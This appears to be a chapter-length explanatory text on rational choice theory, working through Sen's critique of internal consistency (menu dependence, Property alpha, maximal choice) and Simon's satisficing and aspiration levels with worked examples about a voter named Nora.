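Anderson agrees with Sen that committed action is something other than preference satisfaction, but Cudd reports her complaint that he never explained what makes it rational. Anderson's own explanation starts from identity. Nora has to settle who is deciding before she can work out what it is rational to do. If she is deciding alone, she asks "What should I do?", and since her vote changes nothing, she might as well stay at home. But if 30,000 supporters of her party usually stay at home, and she thinks of herself as one of them, she asks "What should we do?" "Nobody should bother" is a bad answer for the group, because together they could win the seat. This gives Nora a reason to vote that she would not have found by considering only the effect of her own vote.

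This fits the way many people talk about voting, but it doesn't by itself show that Nora should vote. Her party needs just over 20,000 of the 30,000, so almost 10,000 could stay at home without changing the outcome. To conclude that she should not be one of them, she needs a further principle, perhaps that it would be unfair to leave the trip to others. She also belongs to a family that wants her home for dinner, so she has to decide which "we" she is reasoning for.

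According to Cudd, Sen replied to Anderson's diagnosis in 2001 by saying that she had misunderstood him, and suggested that the maximising framework could be extended to cover commitment that displaces a person's goals after all. But in 1986 he had described rational choice as avoiding whatever one would reject on reflection, which need not mean maximising anything in particular. Like Anderson and Pettit, Cudd ultimately interprets Sen as holding the more radical view.

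In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen uses a permissive standard of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person can sustain their reasons for it after seriously scrutinising them. Mary, who makes great sacrifices for the social good, can meet this standard, and so can Paul, who pursues only his own interest. Nora is rational to vote, and a neighbour who has thought it over and stays at home may be rational too. Sen can therefore defend committed action against the charge of irrationality without Anderson's theory of identity. He does not try to show that rationality requires Nora to vote, and his standard would not support that conclusion.

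Schmid develops Anderson's idea to defend Sen's most radical claim. Winning the seat, like performing a duet, is a shared goal, so on his view Nora serves a goal that belongs to all the party's supporters when she votes as her part in that effort. Cudd finds nothing mysterious in this, provided that Nora takes the collective goal as at least partly hers. But if she does, Pettit can say that she is acting on her own goal. Schmid's defence succeeds only if "her own goal" means one that she has individually, and Pettit need not use the phrase so narrowly.

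Cudd thinks Sen faces a dilemma. If a commitment moves Nora from outside, her going to vote does not express her agency, but if it moves her from inside, it has not displaced her goals. To solve this, Cudd widens the idea of agency so that responding to norms counts as agency even in people who are not consciously aiming at anything. Someone may vote at every election because their parents did, without thinking about it. Cudd calls this a tacit commitment, and it probably describes many voters. It doesn't describe Nora, who has thought about the rain, the bus and her duty, and made up her mind.

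### Would any choice settle the matter?

We could learn something about Nora's motives by changing her circumstances. The table shows what she would do if she had only one reason for voting and the trip were little trouble.

| Why she votes | Nobody could find out whether she voted | A pill would prevent any guilt | She could get two other people to the polls, but only by missing the vote herself |
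|---|---|---|---|
| To look good to her neighbours | stays at home | votes | whichever impresses them more |
| To avoid feeling guilty | votes | takes the pill and stays at home | whichever leaves her less guilty |
| To raise turnout | votes | votes | gets the other two there |
| Because she accepts a rule that she should vote | votes | votes | votes |

If Nora voted in all three situations, we could reject the first three explanations. Becker's kind of utility function would then be harder to defend, because the most obvious benefits she might get from voting would not explain why she voted.

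But these tests would not distinguish Sen's view from Hausman's or Pettit's, since all three can accept the last row. Hausman would say that voting came first in her all-things-considered ranking each time, Pettit that she had the goal of casting her own vote, and Sen that she was following a rule. Sen himself, citing a contrast drawn by Thomas Nagel, remarks that the observed choices of a person who helps others in order to benefit may look much the same as those of a person who also benefits but helps for another reason. Hausman would have more difficulty with choices that fitted no single ranking, unless he could make them consistent by describing the options in more detail.

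Nora's vote does refute one version of the utility model. If her preferences covered only who wins and how pleasant her evening is, she would have stayed at home. Economists who want to count her duty as a preference must let the outcomes include her own actions. They and Sen can then make the same predictions about her, and disagree only about how to explain her vote. Nora might say, "I didn't want to go, but I thought I should." Sen can take this as a report that something other than her preferences moved her. Hausman and Pettit have to interpret it as a remark about her feelings, because in their sense of "want" she did want to go.

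Whether Sen is right depends largely on what "goal" means. If a goal is whatever a person deliberately sets out to do, then Nora and the airline passenger both act on their own goals, and Sen is wrong to deny it. But in that sense everyone who acts deliberately acts on their own goals, so knowing this doesn't help us predict what anyone will do. If a goal is a state of affairs that a person would like to bring about and would take other chances to promote, Sen is right about both of them. Economists are free to use the wider sense and count commitment as one more preference, but they can't then conclude, just because Nora pursued her goal, that she was glad of the chance or gained anything by it.

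## Can it be rational to choose differently when the menu changes?

At a dinner with colleagues, Nora is next to choose from a fruit basket that holds one mango and two apples. She much prefers mangoes, but she takes an apple because she thinks it rude to take the last mango. If the basket had held a second mango, she would have taken a mango.

Nora may be polite out of duty or because she wants her colleagues to think well of her. Either way, her choices violate WARP, the condition that lets economists recover a ranking from what people choose, so the example doesn't depend on how we classify commitment. In his presidential address to the Econometric Society, *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen used cases like this to argue that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims, values or norms. He developed the idea further in *Maximization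 and the Act of Choice* (1997), which also deals with people who cannot rank all their options.

### The last mango

The smaller basket, S = {m₁, a₁, a₂}, holds one mango and two apples. The larger basket, T = {m₁, m₂, a₁, a₂}, has a second mango. Nora takes an apple from S and a mango from T, and she doesn't mind which apple or which mango.

Nora breaks a condition called Property alpha, which requires anyone willing to choose an option from a menu to be willing to choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. She is willing to choose m₁ from T but not from S, although S is T with one mango removed. The condition sounds hard to deny. For example, if the fastest runner in the world is Kenyan, she must also be the fastest runner in Kenya.

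Anyone who violates alpha also violates WARP. Nora chooses m₁ from T when a₁ is available, but she chooses a₁ and rejects m₁ from S. Any model that gives each fruit one fixed utility will therefore mispredict her choice from at least one of the baskets. Economists cannot avoid this problem by requiring slightly less consistency, because conditions like alpha are already among the weakest in the literature, as Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) point out in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*.

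Sen sees nothing irrational in Nora's behaviour. Osmani quotes his explanation that "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering", which the person maximises. Nora ranks the apples above the mango when offered basket S, and the mangoes above the apples when offered T. Her ranking is menu-dependent because the order of the same two fruits varies with what else is on offer.

More generally, whether choices are consistent depends on what the chooser wants. "It is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other whatever the speaker is trying to achieve, but Nora's choices of an apple on Friday and a mango on Saturday conflict only if we assume something about her aims. They would be puzzling if she cared only about the taste of the fruit. Yet a guest who always took the fruit she liked least could satisfy alpha and WARP. Osmani concludes that internal consistency is neither necessary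 nor sufficient for maximising an objective. Sen's 1995 essay on the subject is titled *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, and his answer was yes.

Manners can produce the same pattern even when nothing is the last of its kind. Suppose Nora wants as much cake as possible but won't take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a more serious case, from work by Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu. A newspaper reader chooses the official government paper when many are on sale. The government then bans all the others except one that usually supports it, and the reader stops reading newspapers in protest. This too violates alpha, because the official paper is still available.

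### When the menu carries information

In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites Nora to tea, and she accepts. If the acquaintance had invited her to have either tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. The extra option would have made her reject the tea she chose from the smaller menu.

Nora's choice changes because she learns something about her host from the second invitation. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, set out the outcomes she might care about. From best to worst, they are tea in a house without cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine. If these have utilities of 10, 5, 0 and −5, and she initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the host uses cocaine, accepting the invitation to tea has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, which is better than staying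 at home. Once the host has offered her cocaine, she knows that tea would be worth 0, so she stays at home.

Nora's beliefs have changed but her utilities have not, and expected utility theory already allows for that. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a similar case in 1957. A customer orders fish when the menu offers steak or fish, but switches to steak on hearing that the restaurant also has frog's legs and snails. The customer believes that only good restaurants serve those, and trusts only good restaurants to cook steak.

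Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether we can describe what a person wants without mentioning the menu. The restaurant customer wants a well-cooked steak, and the menu is only evidence about the cooking. But we can't describe Nora's reason for leaving the mango without saying what else was in the basket. An economist could therefore explain the restaurant and tea choices by modelling people's beliefs better, but would have to change the description of Nora's preferences to explain hers. Both kinds of case count against testing rationality by choices alone, since someone who knew only what the customer ordered would mistake a sensible inference for an error.

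### Who does the choosing

Sen uses the term chooser dependence for the idea that how good an outcome is for you can depend on who chose it. His example is a garden party where one chair is much more comfortable than the rest. You would be delighted if the host told you to sit in it, but if the host lets you choose, you may take a worse one.

Sen distinguishes between culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is only the final result, such as your sitting in the comfortable chair. A comprehensive outcome also includes how the result came about, such as your sitting there because you got to it first. You might rank "comfortable chair, assigned by the host" first, "ordinary chair, chosen by me" second and "comfortable chair, chosen by me" third. This is a reasonable ranking, but a ranking of chairs alone can't replace it, because the comfortable chair comes both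 first and third. Your motive need not be noble, since a guest who wants everyone to think her modest has the same reason to leave the comfortable chair for someone else.

Sen contrasts people with light, which takes the quickest path between two points without choosing it, so physicists can describe it simply by what it minimises. People make choices, and others hold them responsible for those choices, so the act of choosing, as well as its result, can matter to them.

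*Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) describes a dinner guest, Mike, who would accept the last apple if the host handed it to him but won't take it from the plate himself. When a drunken guest sees him looking at it, yells "to hell with good manners" across the room and hands it to him, Mike is embarrassed and declines. In terms of culmination outcomes, he has the same two options every time, an apple or nothing. Alpha compares choices from different menus, but Mike chooses differently from the same menu, so even a theory that lets his ranking vary with the menu couldn't predict what he does. It would also have to include who offered the apple and how.

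### Can we just describe the options better?

An economist could reply that m₁ was a different option in each basket. In the smaller basket it was "the last mango", and in the larger one it was "a mango with another left". If Nora ranks a mango with another left first, an apple second and the last mango third, a single ranking explains both choices and she satisfies alpha.

Sen objects that this kind of reply can make any pattern of choices count as consistent. Suppose we include the whole menu in the description of every option. "m₁ from basket S" then appears only on menu S. Alpha applies only when two menus share an option, and now no two menus do, so Nora could pick fruit at random and still satisfy it. In a passage quoted by Jullien, Sen calls descriptions that change with the menu "quite hopeless" for judging consistency between menus. Bhattacharyya and colleagues confirm formally that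 if every option includes its menu, the standard consistency conditions are logically impossible to violate and are no longer of interest.

Redescribing the options doesn't always go that far. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch imagined his wife offering him two different cakes at dinner. He knows which he would enjoy more, but he wants to work out which one she prefers so that he can leave it for her.

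Suppose Frisch's wife likes walnut cake best, then lemon, then plum, while Frisch prefers lemon to plum. When all three are available, he takes lemon and leaves her the walnut. When there is no walnut cake, he takes plum so that she can have lemon. If we consider only what he eats, he has violated alpha, because he took lemon from three cakes but rejected it from two. The violation disappears if we describe each option by what both of them eat, because his first choice was "lemon for me, walnut for her", which isn't available without the walnut cake.

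This description doesn't include the menu, so the same option can be available on other trays. If only the plum cake were missing, Frisch could still have lemon and leave her the walnut, and alpha would require him to be willing to do so. Alpha therefore still restricts his choices. We have only recognised that he cares about his wife's dessert as well as his own.

The fruit basket lies between these cases. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose treating mangoes from two baskets as the same option unless the baskets differ in a way that matters to the chooser's norms. "The last mango" is then a different option from "a mango with another left", but a mango from a basket with two is the same option as a mango from a basket with three. If Nora takes a mango from three mangoes and two apples, and then an apple from two mangoes and two apples, she violates alpha again, because her rule about the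 last mango applies to neither basket.

But to draw the line in the right place, the economist has to know which norms Nora cares about. She may also be unwilling to take a pear when the host has proudly mentioned growing the apples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think that their method supports Sen's argument. Bossert and Suzumura, who also build norms into the theory, speak instead of a "peaceful co-existence" between the standard approach and Sen's criticism. The two positions are mathematically compatible. But Sen is right that choices alone cannot show that someone is irrational, because the information about norms has to come from somewhere else.

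An economist who sees Nora violate alpha can conclude only that either she is inconsistent or the economist has described her options wrongly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that an observer can never be completely sure which, since Nora may have a concern that nobody has listed. But we needn't excuse every odd choice, because a proposed concern usually has implications for other choices. If Nora's other choices don't fit it, we have reason to doubt that it explains this one.

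### Optimal and maximal options

Nora has a definite ranking of the options in each basket. Sen's other departure from the standard model concerns people who cannot rank every option, even on a single menu.

Let *x R y* mean that *x* is at least as good as *y*, and let *x P y* mean that *x* is strictly better, so that *x R y* holds and *y R x* doesn't. For a menu S, Sen defines two sets:

- The optimal set, B(S, R) = {x ∈ S : x R y for every y ∈ S}, contains the options that are at least as good as everything on the menu.
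- The maximal set, M(S, R) = {x ∈ S : y P x for no y ∈ S}, contains the options that nothing on the menu beats.

In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two haystacks, cannot decide between them and starves. Sen prefers to suppose that it couldn't rank the stacks, perhaps because one was bigger and the other fresher, rather than that it was indifferent, as people often say. An indifferent donkey would regard each stack as at least as good as the other, so both would be optimal and it would lose nothing by eating either. If the donkey can't rank the stacks, neither is at least as good as the other, though both are better than starving. The optimal set from the menu {left, right, starve} is then empty, but the maximal set is {left, right}, because no option is better than either stack. The donkey can therefore avoid starving by accepting a maximal option instead of insisting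 on an optimal one.

We can tell whether the donkey was indifferent or couldn't rank the stacks by adding a handful of hay to the left one. An indifferent donkey should now prefer the left stack, but a donkey that couldn't rank them may well still be unable to.

Some incompleteness is temporary, and the donkey might resolve it by taking a closer look. Osmani stresses that in other cases conflicting values may leave a pair unranked however long the person reflects. Sen's later paper *The importance of incompleteness* considers how unranked pairs arise from rational reflection in both prudential and ethical decisions. Someone may still have to act before finishing the comparison, or when it has no answer. In the lecture *Reason and Justice*, Sen grants that the contrast between maximal and optimal may seem "an esoteric mathematical issue" but says that it matters enormously in practice, including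 for how we assess rival theories of justice. (He has also suggested that Simon's satisficing is a form of maximal choice.)

Some formal results in the 1997 paper clarify how optimal and maximal options are related. Every optimal option is maximal, because nothing can be strictly better than an option that is at least as good as everything else. But a maximal option may not be optimal, as in the donkey's case. A finite menu with a transitive ranking always has at least one maximal option. If you start with any option and keep moving to a strictly better one, you never return to an option you have left, so you must eventually stop at an option that has nothing strictly better than it.

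Sen also shows that we can describe any maximal choice as if it were optimal. We replace the donkey's ranking with one in which *x* is at least as good as *y* whenever *y* is not strictly better than *x*. Unranked pairs then become ties, and the options that were maximal under the old ranking are optimal under the new one. But the new ranking may not be transitive. The donkey appears indifferent between left and right, and between right and left-plus-a-handful, yet it strictly prefers left-plus-a-handful to left. An economist who took these ties for real indifference would misunderstand the donkey and be unable to write a utility function for it.

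Choosing maximal options from a fixed ranking always satisfies alpha, because an option that nothing on a larger menu beats is also unbeaten on any smaller menu drawn from it. But it can violate WARP. The donkey is willing to choose either option from {left, right}. It is willing to choose right but not left from {left, left-plus-a-handful, right}, because the extra handful beats left. This violates WARP because the donkey was willing to choose left when right was available, and now it chooses right and rejects left. Incompleteness alone can therefore produce violations of WARP, but it can't explain Nora's violation of alpha.

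A critic could object that the donkey is vulnerable to a version of the money pump. It might swap left-plus-a-handful for right, since right isn't worse, and then swap right for left, since left isn't worse than right, ending up with a handful less hay. The stamp collector in the original money pump wanted to make each trade, whereas the donkey merely has no objection, so it can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up. This is a reasonable policy, but it makes the donkey's choice depend on its past trades as well as its current options.

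### Restricting the menu first

Nora may rule out the last mango without thinking it an inferior fruit, and then take the best of what remains. Sen models this as a self-imposed constraint. From a menu S, a person first picks out the permissible options, K(S), and then chooses a maximal option from K(S). Nora ranks mangoes above apples in both cases, but she takes an apple from the smaller basket, where K(S) = {a₁, a₂}, and a mango from the larger one, where K(T) = T.

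Bossert and Suzumura use almost the same procedure, representing a norm as a list of options that a person must not choose from particular menus. They assume that the norm always leaves at least one permissible option. Without that assumption, a guest who never takes the last fruit of *any* kind would have no permissible choice if the basket held one mango and one apple and the guest had to take one.

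Sen proves that we can always redescribe constrained choice of this kind as ordinary maximising, by giving Nora a separate ranking for each menu and putting the forbidden options at the bottom. But we generally can't use one ranking for every menu. If Nora always chose a maximal fruit from a fixed ranking, she would satisfy alpha, and she doesn't. A fixed ranking can accommodate a constraint that never changes. If she refused all mangoes because of an allergy, for example, we could put mangoes at the bottom.

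Sen warns against treating the redescription as an explanation. A ranking with the last mango at the bottom correctly predicts that Nora will leave it, but it also suggests that she dislikes it, when she may long for it. He drew a similar distinction between the airline passenger's goals and the norm that limited how far she pursued them.

One problem with K(S) is that it makes norms absolute. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He might take the last mango but leave the last pear, because he doesn't care enough about pears to be rude. Suppose a mango is usually worth 10 to Nora and an apple 6, and the rudeness of taking the last mango takes 5 off its value. She chooses the apple, since 10 − 5 is less than 6. After five years without mangoes, one might be worth 14 to her, and she would take it, since 14 − 5 is more than 6. A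 strong enough craving can change her choice in this way if she is weighing rudeness against pleasure, but not if she has ruled the mango out. Many people probably weigh some norms and treat others as absolute, so economists need both models.

### Dr Chang's coin

Who chooses can also matter in more serious decisions than picking a chair. Sen gives the example of Dr Chang, who has two gravely ill patients and enough medicine for only one. The medicine would give the first patient a 91% chance of recovery and the second a 90% chance. Suppose she would pick the first if she had to choose, but would rather toss a coin than be the person who decides that the second goes without.

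This conflicts with expected utility if the only outcomes are who gets the medicine. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the utilities of giving it to the first and the second patient. She would name the first, so *u*₁ is greater than *u*₂. The coin toss is worth ½*u*₁ + ½*u*₂, which must be less than *u*₁. She violates the independence axiom. Since she prefers treating the first patient to treating the second, she should like "heads the first, tails the first" at least as much as "heads the first, tails the second". But "heads the first, tails the first" just gives the medicine to the first patient, and she prefers the coin toss to that.

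She isn't indifferent between the patients either, since she would then have no reason to prefer the coin to naming one of them. Tossing it lowers the chance of a recovery from 91% to 90.5%, which means one fewer recovery in every 200 such decisions, on average. That loss seems defensible if it gives both patients an equal chance of being chosen. If the second patient had only a 20% chance of recovery, the coin would lower the overall chance to 55.5%, and tossing it would be much harder to defend.

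We can restore expected utility by distinguishing "the first patient gets the medicine because Dr Chang picked them" from "the first patient gets the medicine because the coin came up heads". As with the mango, this is reasonable if she cares about the difference, but independence would rule nothing out if we described every prize by the whole gamble it came from. Sen accepts that Dr Chang is a maximiser, provided that what she maximises can depend on how the decision was made. He denies only that a rational person must have a complete ranking of culmination outcomes that stays the same whatever else is on the menu and whoever does the choosing.

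## How does Simon think people choose when they cannot find the best option?

Dr Chang has only two patients to choose between, and she knows each one's chance of recovery. Simon was more interested in people who know much less about their options. In 1934 and 1935 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the playgrounds' purpose, but they kept quarrelling over how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising children's play. Simon's economics textbooks implied that they should shift money between the two until the last dollar spent on each did the same amount of good.

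In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon recalled that the managers didn't divide playground spending by comparing the good an extra dollar would do in each use, because nobody could measure it. The public works manager thought of a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation manager thought of it as a place for children to play with adult guidance, and each judged spending accordingly. Simon later found a similar pattern among business executives who read about the same struggling company. Those in sales tended to see a sales problem, while those in manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation.

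Simon concluded that people who can't find the best option search until they find one that meets some standard, and then take it. He called this satisficing, and gave the first formal model of it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists now describe the model as one of bounded rationality, meaning reasonable choice by someone with limited information, time and computing power. Giarlotta and Petralia point out in *Simon's bounded rationality* (2024) that Simon didn't use the phrase until 1957. It is now used more broadly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to a wide range of theories that drop the assumption of perfect rationality.

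### What finding the best option would take

Simon begins with three standard rules for rational choice. Under these rules, people who know what each option will lead to choose the one with the best outcome. If they know only the probabilities, they choose the option with the highest expected utility. If they don't know even the probabilities, they can choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

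To follow the expected-utility rule, a person must be able to do all of these things:

- list every outcome that each option might have, so that nothing unforeseen can happen;
- attach a probability to each outcome;
- put a value on each outcome, and say of any two whether one is better or they are equally good;
- work out which option has the highest average.

Simon calls this global rationality. He says there is a complete lack of evidence that people perform such computations when a choice is at all complex. That doesn't prove they don't, and Simon concedes that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind. He based his suggestions about how people might choose instead on what he called "casual empiricism", and he did not try to measure how often people use each of them.

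### Looking for a good move

Simon's first simplification is to give outcomes only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A man selling his house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and anything less is not. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 would then both count as satisfactory, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon answers that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller may never have to choose between those two. He also suggests that extra money may matter so little above a certain point that two values are a fair approximation. The first answer is better, since most sellers would care about an extra $9,000.

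The second simplification is to gather information only where it might help. Suppose Nora has an interview in another city at noon. She could get there by dozens of combinations of trains, coaches and lifts from friends, and at first she has only a vague idea of when each would arrive. Any arrival before noon is satisfactory, so she looks up the early trains. The 8.10 would get her there at 10.30, or at 11.30 if she missed her connection and took the next train. She books it without checking the coaches because, in Simon's terms, all its possible outcomes are satisfactory.

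Chess players do much the same in the middle of a game. White picks a move that might lead to a clearly won position, then considers how Black could reply. If one of Black's replies would spoil the plan, White drops the move and tries another. Simon estimated how much work this saves. Eight moves by each player can go in about 10²⁴ legal ways, which corresponds to roughly 32 possible moves at each turn. Examining all of these sequences at a billion a second would take more than 30 million years. When Simon followed roughly the players' method in two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

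The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's research on expert chess players provides better evidence than the two positions Simon analysed himself. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon reports that de Groot's work and the studies that followed it found that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move. They can search so little partly because they remember many common patterns of pieces and what to do about them. Simon admits that looking for won positions simplifies a game only if players can recognise enough of them. A beginner who can't do this gains little from the method.

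The requirement that every possible outcome be satisfactory is also very strict. The railway line could always close, and then Nora would miss her interview whichever train she had booked. In a 1953 draft of the paper, Simon listed two looser rules. An option passes the first if its average payoff is high enough, and the second if the chance of a payoff below the standard is small enough, such as 1%. These rules are more sensible when outcomes are uncertain, but to apply them exactly Nora would need to know the probabilities, which the simpler rule doesn't require.

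### Several standards and no common scale

Simon complains that classical theory leaves no room for "the incomparability of oranges and apples". Under that theory, someone who compares jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige has to combine all of these into a single number. He suggests setting a separate standard for each instead. An option is satisfactory if it meets every standard, meaning that *V*ᵢ ≥ *k*ᵢ for every *i*, where *V*ᵢ is the option's payoff on the *i*th criterion and *k*ᵢ is the standard for that criterion.

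Suppose Nora is looking for a new job and wants at least $40,000 a year, a journey of at most 45 minutes, and work that she would rate at least 5 out of 10 for interest. Four jobs come up, and she considers them in this order:

| Job | Salary | Journey | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $52,000 | 30 minutes | 3 |
| Archive | $41,000 | 40 minutes | 6 |
| Charity | $36,000 | 15 minutes | 9 |
| Museum | $44,000 | 25 minutes | 8 |

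She rejects the bank because the work is dull, takes the archive job because it meets all three standards, and never looks at the other two jobs. She has not had to decide how many dollars a more interesting job is worth. A maximiser with a complete ranking would have to know this to compare the bank with the charity.

But the museum pays more than the archive, is closer and is more interesting. If Nora had seen the museum's advertisement first, she would have ended up with a better job in her own judgement, with the same standards. Her choice is maximal in Sen's sense among the jobs she has examined, since the archive and the bank are each better than the other in some respect, but it isn't maximal among all four. The order of search also makes the model hard to test. Simon says that if a chess player has several winning moves, we can't predict which one the player will choose, because we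 have no theory of the order in which the player will think of them. The model makes more definite predictions when something outside the person fixes the order, as when buyers make their offers on different days.

Another difficulty is that few people are as rigid as Nora, who would turn down a job paying $39,999 however interesting it was. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) develops a version of Simon's model with soft thresholds, which allow some tolerance around each standard.

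The same arithmetic covers two other kinds of decision. When a committee must agree, *V*₁ and *V*₂ can be the payoffs to different members, and a satisfactory option is one that every member can accept. When one person faces an uncertain choice, *V*₁ and *V*₂ can be the payoffs in different possible outcomes, and a satisfactory option guarantees a minimum payoff.

### When nothing on offer is good enough

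If Nora wanted $45,000 instead of $40,000, none of the four jobs would satisfy her. Simon deals with this by letting the standard change. He calls the standard that separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes an "aspiration level", a term he takes from psychologists such as Kurt Lewin, who had found that people's aspirations rise and fall with experience. People come to expect more when they easily find satisfactory options, and less when they keep failing to find one.

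People who lower their aspirations as they search will tend to find a satisfactory option eventually. If Nora lowers her salary requirement little by little, the museum job becomes satisfactory once she reaches $44,000. But the museum may have hired someone else by then, and her rent may limit how far she can lower her requirement. Raising aspirations helps with the opposite problem. If too many options are satisfactory, a higher standard will rule most of them out.

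The job Nora ends up with also depends on which of her aspirations falls. If she holds out for $45,000 but gradually accepts duller work, she will be satisfied with the bank job. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), Simon says that aspirations gradually fall on one or more dimensions until an option is satisfactory on all of them, but he doesn't say which aspirations fall first. He adds that it usually takes a large gain on one dimension to make up for a small loss on another. Nora may therefore find it hard to give up a short commute she is used to, while someone who has never had one may gladly take the same job.

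People can also respond to failure by looking for more options. Simon distinguishes between all the options a person has and the usually much smaller set they consider. Instead of lowering her standards, Nora could start reading advertisements from the next town. Simon gave some students and friends a problem with a fixed list of options, including one that could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to work out the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the list and tried to invent safer options. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) turns this part of the theory into an algorithm in which managers can adjust both their aspirations and the range of options they search.

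Simon calls people more persistent, but not more rational, if they respond to failure mainly by widening the search. To say whether Nora should keep looking or settle for less, we would have to measure the benefits and drawbacks of further search for her on a single scale. Simon argues that she usually doesn't know what these are.

### Selling a house in three days

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon works out what a seller would have to know to set the best aspiration level. In a small version of his problem, a woman has three days to sell her house. Each day's best offer is equally likely to be $100,000, $120,000, $140,000 or $160,000, and she cannot return to an offer she has refused. On the third day she must accept whatever she is offered. Waiting costs her nothing.

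We can find her best policy by working backwards:

- On day three she takes any offer, so she expects (100 + 120 + 140 + 160) / 4 = 130.
- On day two she should therefore refuse anything below 130. Half the time she gets 140 or 160, which average 150, and half the time she waits and expects 130. Before the day's offer arrives, she expects ½ × 150 + ½ × 130 = 140.
- On day one she should refuse anything below 140. Half the time she gets 140 or 160, and half the time she waits and expects 140. Overall, she expects ½ × 150 + ½ × 140 = 145.

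Each day's threshold is the price she would expect to get if she refused that day's offer and chose the best thresholds for later days. Simon proves that this holds for any distribution of offers.

Some sellers, by contrast, know nothing about probabilities. They set one standard for the first two days and, like the first seller, accept any offer on day three.

| Rule on days one and two | Expected price |
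|---|---|
| Best policy: at least 140, then at least 130 | 145 |
| Accept 120 or more | 139.4 |
| Accept 140 or more | 145 |
| Accept 160 only | 143.1 |

A seller who always took the first offer would get 130 on average, so even the worst of these standards gains her 9.4. The seller who insists on 140 does as well as possible because no offer falls between 130 and 140. This is luck, since she has no way of knowing that 140 is the right figure.

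To find the best policy, the first seller needed what Simon calls "virtually complete information" about the distribution of offers on every remaining day. Once she has set her thresholds, she needs only to compare each offer with that day's threshold. Simon thinks real sellers settle for "a more bumbling kind of rationality". They start with a high price, watch what buyers offer, and adjust until they get an offer they accept, without calculating any probabilities. In this example, such a seller might accept no less than 160 on day one, no less than 140 on day two and any offer on day three. She would expect ¼ × 160 + ¾ × 140 = 145, the same as the first seller, who knows all the odds.

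Adjustment matters more when the seller has misjudged the market. Suppose every offer is 40 lower, leaving possible offers of 60, 80, 100 and 120. The best policy would now yield 105 on average. A seller who insists on 140 will refuse everything until day three and expect only 90. If she asks for 140 on day one, sees how low the offer is, and comes down to 100 on day two, she expects 100. She recovers two thirds of the 15 she would have lost by insisting on 140, without learning the distribution of offers. But she could also lower her price too far, since nothing in the model ensures that she adjusts by the right amount.

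### How much the surroundings help

Unlike a seller who can lower her price, an animal can't decide to need less food. Simon considered this kind of problem in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), where he asked how simple a creature's way of choosing could be if it only had to survive. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, he describes the paper as a model of how an organism in a maze could meet many different needs at a satisfactory level.

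The creature wanders at random until it sees food and then goes straight to it. It cannot compare one heap of food with another, and it makes no plans. Whether it survives depends on how common food is, how many paths branch from each junction, how far it can see, and how long it can go between meals.

Suppose one junction in 10,000 has food, each junction has ten new paths leading on from it, and the creature can see three junctions ahead. Every move brings 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 new junctions into view, so it has about a 9.5% chance of spotting food. If it can make 100 moves between meals, it must spot food within the first 97 to reach it in time. Its chance of failing is 0.9999 to the power of 97,000, or about one in 16,000. This creature does very well with almost no intelligence. But if it could see only two junctions ahead, or if food were ten times rarer, it would have about a 38% chance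 of starving before its next meal.

A creature that also needs water can store some of each and look for whichever is running low. It doesn't need a utility function to compare the value of food and water. In one respect this example supports satisficing better than the house sale does, because food beyond what the creature needs may be of no use to it. But the example is very simple, and most people want much more than to avoid starvation.

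Simon retold the model in a short story about a man named Hugo, who wanders through a castle where a few of the rooms have food on the tables. The doors are clear glass, so when Hugo is hungry he can stand at each exit in turn and look five or six rooms ahead for his next meal.

Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, stresses how much of Simon's explanation depends on the surroundings. Simon noted that his creature resembled the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's small wheeled robots, which steered towards light. But Miłkowski argues that Simon also needed to know how a creature processes information, because the limits on that processing stay the same when it moves somewhere new. In the example, the short-sighted creature and the long-sighted one have very different prospects in the same maze.

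### A good answer and a good way of finding one

Simon later distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" within the limits that conditions impose. It is procedurally rational if it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". If Nora picks a job by throwing a dart at the advertisements and happens to hit the best one, her choice is substantively but not procedurally rational. If she compares the jobs carefully and takes one with a firm that unexpectedly goes bankrupt, her choice may be procedurally but not substantively rational.

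One of Simon's examples is finding the cheapest diet that contains enough protein, vitamins and minerals. If we know the prices and contents of the foods, the problem has a definite answer, and a computer can find it. An economist who assumes that people are substantively rational can predict what they will eat from their goal and the price list, without knowing anything about how they think. Simon says this freed economics from any dependence on psychology.

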